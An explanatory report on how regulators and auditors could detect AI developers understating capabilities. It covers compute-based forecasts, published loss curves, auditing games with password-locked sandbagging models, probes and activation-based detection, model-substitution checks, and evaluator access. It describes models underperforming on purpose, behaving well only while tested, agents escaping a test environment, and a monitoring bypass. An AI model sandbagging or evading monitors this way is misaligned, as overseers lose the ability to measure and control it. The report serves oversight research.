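A developer can also understate the capabilities of a model whose training it has fully declared. The company whose model broke into 60 practice networks could account for every chip-hour of the training run, let inspectors repeat any part of it, and still report a score of 40. The test that produced the lower score might have used a few chips for an afternoon, and no check on the data centre would show that the testers hadn't given the model a command line.

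## Estimating a developer's capability from public evidence

Most people who suspect a developer of understating its capabilities can't inspect its data centres, but they can use its computing power, spending, staff and past models to estimate what it should be able to do. The shortfall test compares this estimate with what the developer reports. A report far below the estimate is a reason to ask questions.

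Suppose a developer's last model was as good as its rivals'. The developer then spends twice as much as they do for a year and reports a new model barely better than the old one. Something may have gone wrong, or the developer may have more capability than it admits.

### From computing power to a predicted score

Forecasters often start from scaling laws. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and researchers call its average error the loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, that predicts the loss from the training compute. A simple version is

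L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A and α are constants estimated from the earlier runs. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss above E by about 11%.

Loss is hard for outsiders to use because companies seldom publish it and because it doesn't translate neatly into particular abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, is more convenient for comparing companies. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer that hid six months of progress would hide about 7 points.

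*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. That gain is not much larger than an ordinary surprise. Most new records had improved on the last by between 0.3 and 3.2 points, though OpenAI's o1 gained 6 in December 2024. The scores are also uncertain, with 90% intervals about 6 points wide for the top models.

Suppose forecast errors for honest developers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. An honest developer would fall at least 7 points short of its forecast about 4% of the time, so someone who checked ten developers every quarter and flagged each such shortfall would get one or two false alarms a year. If 2% of developers were hiding six months of progress and the test caught half of them, only about a fifth of the alarms would be genuine. Hiding a year of progress would be much easier to detect,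 because honest developers would almost never fall 14 points short.

### Shortfalls with innocent causes

The test would have given a false alarm about Meta in April 2025. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 on the index, 14 points below OpenAI's o3, which was released ten days later. Meta was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, so an outsider might have suspected it of hiding a year of progress. It is much more likely that the model was disappointing, and failed or disappointing training runs use up chips just as successful ones do.

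Companies also adopt new methods at different times. In August 2025, Anthropic's best public model was more than 5 points behind OpenAI's. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. If Anthropic adopted it later, OpenAI's trend would have been a poor guide to what Anthropic could do between those dates.

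Forecasts of capability from compute also depend on how efficiently a developer uses it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more, but warns that changing the assumptions could move some estimates by almost another factor of ten. Small experiments may not show how much a method improves efficiency at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger.

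A company's chip count can mislead too, because much of its computing may go to customers. A developer with 500,000 chips that uses 400,000 to serve customers has 100,000 left for research, the same as a developer with 200,000 chips that uses half of them to serve customers.

Benchmarks have a different problem once models score near the maximum. If two models score 97% and 98% on an old test, the second could be slightly or vastly better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure". Results also depend on which benchmarks the forecaster picks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. The fourth tested models on coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not emphasised.

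A developer can appear to understate its capabilities because its own measurements are more realistic than the public ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models should manage according to benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The more likely explanation for the gap is that real work is messier than a test, but an outsider who trusted the benchmarks might suspect both companies of greatly understating their capabilities.

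### What OpenAI's loss curve revealed

In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual chance to check their estimates of its capabilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on company code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

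According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, expressed as log-perplexity, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely options. A log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 options.

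The evaluator METR analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Using data on 13 models, it fitted one straight line up to February 2026 and a steeper one after it. OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year and then fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the multiple ranges from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

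Outsiders could have guessed some of this. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that the jump fits what people already knew. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, codenamed Spud, as the result of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and used computing power it had previously had no good use for. This innocent explanation is plausible, and gw criticised METR for leaving it out. But gw wrote after seeing the curve, and the public facts suggested that OpenAI's pretraining had improved without showing by how much.

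Someone relying on capability indices would have missed the faster fall in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a break in trend when it began. Outsiders also could not know the loss of OpenAI's next internal model, which METR left out of its fit. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this model was a further step beyond GPT-6.2.

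A model's benchmark scores can improve without its loss falling, because pretraining is only part of how a model gets better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index (129 and 147 in Epoch's own table). Either gap is more than a year of progress at the usual rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights anyone can download and estimated that, among those with the same loss, index scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did. If the same holds for closed models, a developer could publish an accurate loss curve and still leave out about half of its progress.

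A developer could also manipulate the loss itself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z came up, so its loss would understate its ability. Honest figures may also mislead. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though he doubts this. He also notes that the held-out dataset is small.

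Anthropic published its own curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presented it as a response to OpenAI's and remarked that companies rarely share such data. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two curves use different datasets, so outsiders can't tell from them which company is ahead. A month earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

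### Traces of models that nobody outside can use

An unreleased model sometimes produces something that outsiders can check. After Anthropic announced that an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, it could hardly have persuaded anyone that Fable 5 was its most capable model. A proof sets a minimum for the model's mathematical ability, but it gives little idea of how well the model would do at biology, or how many attempts and how much expert help the proof took.

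Researchers can look for patterns across many such results. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. If one company's staff suddenly began publishing far more discoveries, outsiders might reasonably ask what tools they were using. But a company can choose not to publish its discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic discoveries until December.

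Staff output is another clue. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as they had before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled the pace of individual researchers' work. This estimate also relied on a figure the company had volunteered.

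Security incidents can reveal abilities that a company did not plan to demonstrate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) drew attention to OpenAI's report on a breach of its own infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during evaluations called ExploitGym. If a model gets into a system that its developer meant to protect, a low hacking score for that model is hard to believe. But the public will learn of an incident confined to the company only if the company or an employee reports it.

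The delay between internal use and release can produce a shortfall even if the developer is honest. In METR's chart of Anthropic's models, the same commentator found internal versions scoring 1.6 to 1.7 points differently from public ones with the same date. That gap equals about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year. Other delays have been much longer. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. At 14 points a year, a six-month delay accounts for the whole 7-point shortfall in the earlier example.

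### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

Google DeepMind described the effect of AI on its own research in two ways within two months. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

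In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's most senior executives, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The October account would reassure regulators worried about runaway progress, and the November one would appeal to investors, which could make a reader suspicious. The difference could also be innocent, since Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models than the October report covered. A company can also release models more often without improving their capabilities any faster.

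Both accounts could be true of the same period. Suppose AI lets Google's researchers do 50% more work, but each improvement now takes 50% more work to find. Progress would continue at the same rate, and AI would still be a major factor, because without it the rate would have fallen by a third. The two statements alone justify asking Google for an explanation, but not much more. Google could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing its internal index for October and November, along with an estimate of what its researchers would have achieved without AI.

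### DeepSeek's reported costs and chips

The best-known dispute of this kind is about inputs. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek's technical report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the cost of developing the model.

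DeepSeek-V3 seemed too capable for its reported training cost. It scored 133 on Epoch's index, compared with 129 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier. Meta had reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train that model, 11 times the figure reported for V3. Even if training efficiency improved tenfold every year, five months would account for only a 2.6-fold reduction in chip-hours.

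American export controls also gave DeepSeek a reason to understate what chips it had. Nvidia couldn't sell its H100 in China, so it designed the H800, a version with slower connections, which it could sell there until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it couldn't talk about. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, more carefully estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips from the same generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion.

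The figures for V3 itself are plausible, though. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) used for each token (piece of text), times the number of tokens in the training data. For V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To do that in 2.788 million chip-hours, the H800s would have to average about a third of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary. Much of the saving came from the design, since V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion. Dario Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek and who favours export controls, wrote in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual decline in costs.

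DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips covers a single training run, while SemiAnalysis's 50,000 covers everything the company and its parent, a hedge fund, could use, so the two are compatible. The dispute is about the other chips. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get around export controls. Nvidia responded that its own review found DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned some older A100 chips and had used them in preparatory work on its reasoning model, R1.

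Three questions about DeepSeek remain unresolved: how many restricted chips it had, how it got them, and how much it spent on research and failed runs. The answers affect estimates of what it could build next. A forecaster who assumed that the company had only 2,048 chips would have given it about one twenty-fourth of the computing power that SemiAnalysis estimated.

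## Testing whether a model can do more than reported

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that testing a system that may be underperforming on purpose can establish the least it can do, but not the most. A success therefore proves more than a failure, but it counts only if nobody helped the model and the model hadn't seen the solution in training.

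Repeating a test reduces doubt about what a model can do, but only under the setup tested. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 1% of attempts. If testers try ten times, there is a 90% chance that every attempt fails. They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. Even after 300 failures, they would know little about what the model could do with better tools or further training.

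This asymmetry favours an auditor who suspects understatement. If a developer reports that its model broke into 40 networks and an auditor gets it to break into 55, the auditor has proved that the model can do more than reported. The auditor still hasn't proved that the developer knew this, because the auditor may be better at elicitation.

### What a low score has to come with

A score of 40 means little unless the developer also describes the test. Readers need to know which version of the model the developer tested, whether any filters were running, what tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and how much time and computing power each attempt could use. They also need to know how hard the testers tried to improve the result, including whether they trained the model on similar tasks.

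Scores at several levels of effort are more useful than a single score. Suppose the model breaks into 40 networks with one attempt each, 48 with three and 60 with ten. The score is still climbing, so a careful reader wouldn't treat 60 as the limit. If it had levelled off at 41 after three attempts, more attempts would probably not help much, though giving the model a command line still might. A developer that publishes only the first figure hides this pattern without reporting a false number.

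### Early experiments on holding back

The experiments by van der Weij and colleagues, described earlier, show that an evaluator can't rule out sandbagging by checking that a model seems generally competent. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives a score of about 25%.

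A test score alone could in principle reveal deliberate underperformance, because a model that knows the right answers and avoids them should do worse than guessing. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it failed. When told to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers. One model chose option E 21 percentage points more often. That shift would have been easy to spot, but larger models may underperform in less obvious ways.

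### An auditing game with five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most informative test of detection methods so far, a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had made any of the models. The blue team could compare each model with a small one that it knew to be honest.

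The red team made the job harder by giving some of the models odd but harmless habits. It also trained the two sandbagging models to copy a real, weaker model. Van der Weij and colleagues had managed this only moderately well, but the red team succeeded. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, the model Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it. The small model it was copying answered 6. The explanations given with all three answers were in much the same style.

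The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
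| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but fond of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The team's percentages probably exaggerate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for an honest one. With only five models and one blue team, the game can't give reliable detection rates. But it shows that competent people with several weeks of working time can badly misjudge which models are sandbagging.

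### Further training

Training was the blue team's most effective method. For each task, the team trained the suspect model repeatedly on one example of a stronger model solving a problem, then measured the improvement. This restored all of Cedar's hidden performance. After the game, the researchers found that the same training would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points. The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train on those exercises.

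Honest models can improve too, which makes a gain hard to interpret. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The size of a gain can also mislead. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so most of its 35-point gain wasn't ability that the red team had hidden.

A regulator may not need to know which part of the increase was hidden to choose safeguards, though it matters for deciding whether the developer misled anyone. If a single example is enough to take a model from 40 networks to 60, anyone who obtained the model could do the same, so the safeguards should match the higher figure.

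### Adding noise

Random changes to a model's weights normally make it perform worse. If the model is sandbagging, they may disrupt the underperformance before they damage its underlying ability, so its score goes up. Such a rise had looked like a promising sign of sandbagging in earlier experiments, and when Taylor and colleagues told models to sandbag, the random changes typically doubled their scores.

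The method worked much less well on Cedar and Oak. A model's best score with noise was on average 9% above its normal score on tasks where it was sandbagging, and 4% above on tasks where it was performing well. The gains in the two cases overlapped heavily, so an auditor who saw a gain of 6% would have learned very little. The method also requires many repeated runs, which gets expensive when each task takes a model hours.

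### Comparing related tasks

A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones may be holding back. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of up to 192 models to estimate how difficult each question was, then looked for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was improbable given their overall score. At a threshold that would falsely flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught at least 80% of cases in which a model held back on only some questions.

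Those rates would still produce mostly false alarms if sandbagging were uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 models were sandbagging, the method would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 95 others. The experiment also tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and "sandbagging" meant following an instruction to be extremely cautious. A model trained to hide its hacking ability might leave a less obvious pattern, particularly if, like Cedar, it copied the mistakes of a real weaker model.

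Auditors can also train a model on one task and see whether it improves on others. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, because it was performing below its ability on nearly every task. Oak's hacking score didn't change when the blue team trained it on other subjects. A developer that wanted to hide one dangerous ability would presumably build a model more like Oak.

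### Examining internal activity

A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as the pattern that appears when it says something false. In the auditing game, probes for deception reacted strongly to Cedar across many tests. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. Its caution was partly justified, because the probes also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had planted in Baobab to trigger the probes, and they didn't work on Oak.

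Later results support the blue team's caution. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, including models that did badly at maths in English but normally in other languages. They tested two kinds of probe and a third detector based on the probabilities a model gives to its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, and is 0.5 for guessing. The detectors had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models told to lie, but scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in an influential earlier result, which was that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. The corrected figure was 73%.

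A separate AI model that read the suspects' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding. Cedar's reasoning revealed nothing, because the red team had trained it to make the weaker model's mistakes directly. Models can also write false reasoning. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that, in an earlier experiment, leading models could sandbag without alerting such a monitor 16% to 36% of the time.

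Changing a model's internal activity has produced better results than reading it. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) made three small models sandbag on school science questions. They found that a single direction in a model's internal activity usually carried the decision to hold back before the model settled on an answer. Resetting the activity along that direction at the right point restored most of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 cases, with a median recovery of 96%.

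Resetting the single value failed in all 15 cases where the researchers had used another kind of lock, which alters the model's internal activity across many layers. They could open that lock by replaying the internal activity that a password produces. A wrong password worked as well as the right one if it had the same format, but an auditor would have to guess that format. Resetting the single value requires examples of the model answering honestly, which a dishonest developer would be unlikely to provide. Both techniques also require the model's weights, and an auditor who has those can usually try further training instead.

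### When the developer controls the test

A cooperative developer that worries about its own model is well placed to test it, because it has the weights, earlier versions and training records. It can also train the model on each task before testing it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a short-term precaution, because they found sandbagging easier to remove than to detect. The training may not work for open-ended tasks such as research, which have no correct example to copy. A model could also perform well only when it recognised that it was being trained.

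A dishonest developer would have advantages that the red team lacked. The red team had to hand over the weights and let the blue team change every prompt, and it couldn't train its models specifically to defeat probes. A company could offer access only through its own servers, forbid testers from training the model further, and practise against every published detection method.

A developer might understate its capabilities without a sandbagging model, by testing its real model with weak elicitation or sending a weaker one. A weaker model would be hard to catch with the methods above. Yew, for example, was a small model with extra layers that did nothing. It performed as well as it could, so a perfect sandbagging detector would have correctly cleared it. If a developer sent Yew in place of its best model, the regulator would still have the wrong idea of what the company could do.

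### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Auditors can ask the model a set of questions during the official test, later ask the same questions of the model that customers or engineers use, and compare the answers. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditors first have to measure how often its answers vary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 16 online models with 500 questions each, and report that it can reveal a change of model even when the replacement has similar overall ability. The method is cheap and needs no access to the weights, but it is new, and a developer that recognised the questions could send them to the model used in the official test.

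A cryptographic commitment gives a more exact answer. The developer computes a hash of the tested model's weights, the kind of short code described earlier for data-centre traffic, and deposits it with the regulator. An inspector can later hash the weights on the company's servers and check whether the codes match. Hashing is decades old and takes little computing. But a match shows that two files are identical, not which file produced a particular output. Cryptographers can prove that an output came from the committed weights without revealing the weights, but for large models these proofs have needed far more computing than producing the output.

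Secure hardware could do the same job faster by having the chip sign a statement of which model it ran. But the security flaws described earlier matter more when the chip's owner is the suspect.

A useful commitment would have to cover the filters, standing instructions and tools as well as the weights. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have very different hacking scores, but their weights would produce the same hash.

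Even an auditor who is certain of having the right model may miss capabilities hidden in it. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a secret trigger that no feasible amount of outside testing would reveal.

### Testing as a game

Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat a test as a game against an opponent that may adapt to the test. In their example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new coding assistant is hostile. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees no sabotage, uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks.

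If a hostile assistant sabotaged 1% of tasks regardless of the circumstances, a clean record would reduce the chance that it was hostile to less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that could recognise tests would behave well until they were over, so a clean record would leave the company's estimate of that chance at 50%. If the assistant couldn't tell tests from real work, and gained nothing from behaving well, its best plan would be to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It would then have a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passed, it would sabotage about ten real tasks. In that case, the tests would catch most hostile assistants and limit how much the others sabotaged.

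A developer that understates its model's capabilities wants the model to fail in tests and succeed everywhere else. The developer usually doesn't have to guess which requests are tests, because they come from an evaluator's account on an agreed date. It is like the assistant that recognises every test, so running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 wouldn't help the auditor.

The auditor could instead buy access as an ordinary customer and mix the tests with normal requests, making them hard to tell apart. A model that can break into 60 networks would then have to fail a third of the hacking tasks it could do, for every customer, to look like one that can break into only 40. If customers paid $900 million a year for similar security work and revenue fell in proportion, the developer would lose $300 million a year, as much as the safeguards it was trying to avoid would cost. This method gives no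 protection against understating abilities that few customers pay for, such as designing pathogens.

A developer could pass a test before launch and switch to a stronger version afterwards, so auditors need to return without warning. Kovařík and colleagues mention a similar case in which HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began rejecting them after a software update, which HP had set to take effect months later.

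Internal models are harder to test because the developer can mark its own requests. Kovařík and colleagues show that if real use often contains a sign that never appears in tests, a hostile system's best plan can be to behave well until it sees the sign. Running more tests then doesn't help. A password known only to the company's engineers would be such a sign. An auditor could instead pick some of the engineers' past requests at random and rerun them unchanged, including any password. If the model did much better on those than on comparable test questions, the developer would have to explain why. This works only if the developer can't edit the records first and the auditor knows the internal model exists.

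## Auditors inside the company and employees who speak up

An auditor who tests only the model a developer hands over can't tell whether the developer has a better one. In the running example, where a model broke into 60 practice networks and its developer reported 40, the auditor would need access inside the company to find the understatement.

The auditor would need a list of every model the company has, including those it never plans to release, and a way to check the list, such as records of which models the engineers' requests go to. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers write a system card before they start using a model internally and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Those cards would be a good start on the list. The auditor would also need the logs of every test, which may still include the run that scored 60 even if the report left it out. It would need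 to question the testers, who know whether they gave the model a command line and whether anyone told them to stop early. It would have to choose its own tests, since a developer could pick ones that its model does badly on. And it would have to be free to publish its findings or take them to the regulator, because a company that had understated its model's score would already know the score was too low.

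### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

An auditor with all this access may still have a reason not to use it. In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a customer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat.

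Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Measuring everything properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so evidently many auditors weren't doing it.

The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants:

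- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, and that 73% of plants were at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the colleges repeated the measurements, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut this to about 5%.

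Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. Better incentives therefore improved the reports without anyone having to find more honest auditors. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, responded by polluting less. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together.

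An AI developer has much the same incentive as these plants, since both want a reading just under a limit. A regulator could easily copy the central fund by charging developers a levy and paying auditors from it. Random assignment of auditors would be harder, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

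The repeat visits are the hardest part to copy. A chimney usually emits about as much soot one week as the next, and anyone with the right equipment can measure it. With an AI model, a higher score on a repeat test may only mean that the second team was better at eliciting the model's abilities. A regulator could partly solve this problem by paying auditors a bonus for each ability they demonstrate beyond what the developer reported. The bonus would reward effort, and a successful demonstration, such as breaking into a computer system, is hard to fake.

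Gujarat's regulator also had strong powers to act on the reports. In the year before the study, it disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. Truthful audits would probably change an AI developer's behaviour less if its regulator could impose only small fines.

### How much an audit can rule out

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. Fortune (2026) described its purpose as stopping AI companies from assessing themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), indicating how much confidence an audit justifies. It also gives cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

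| Level | What the auditors get | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks of remote access to a model, some documents and a few interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months of access, with samples of test logs, compute records and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Hidden models and training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
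| AAL-3 | Years of access to any system, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Rigged monitoring equipment and collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Permanent access for several teams, with surprise inspections and records that show tampering | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. It could catch a developer that had reported only its most convenient scores, and might catch one that had recorded a score of 40 after measuring 60. But it would assume the company wasn't actively deceiving it, so it could easily miss a stronger model that the company hadn't mentioned. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, but they would need compute accounting that can reveal undeclared training runs, and much of that technology isn't ready. Brundage and colleagues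 thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Those audits would be much better at catching carelessness than deliberate understatement. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate models, so they may gain if companies buy more audits. But the paper says plainly what the cheaper audits can't detect.

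### What evaluators can see today

METR has probably had the broadest access of any outside evaluator. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The companies could not veto publication. But an evaluator with this access generally has to rely on a company to identify its most capable internal model.

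METR also depends on the goodwill of the companies it evaluates. They give it access and tokens for its research, and a company that disliked its findings could stop inviting it. In this respect, METR is more like Gujarat's auditors under the old rules than under the new ones.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as a company's own risk team, usually at desks in its offices. METR tried a small version of this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking parts of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Changing one setting disguised the source of an agent's traffic, so the system stopped monitoring it. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A similar gap in a company's usage records could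 hide a secret model from an auditor who relied on those records to check the company's list of models.

A later assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour but spent six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and used about $400,000 worth of AI to analyse them, though the AI was often unreliable. They couldn't question the model involved. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the review.

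Neither assessment checked for understated capabilities. Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to start with how AI agents are monitored, what security controls apply to them, and whether models behave as their developers intend. They list capability testing only as a possible extension. An evaluator checking what a company's agents do would have a good chance of noticing an undeclared model, but finding a misleading score would require an evaluator whose job included the capability evaluations.

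Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently and giving them company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months, and that the company give them any information they ask for unless it gives a specific reason to refuse.

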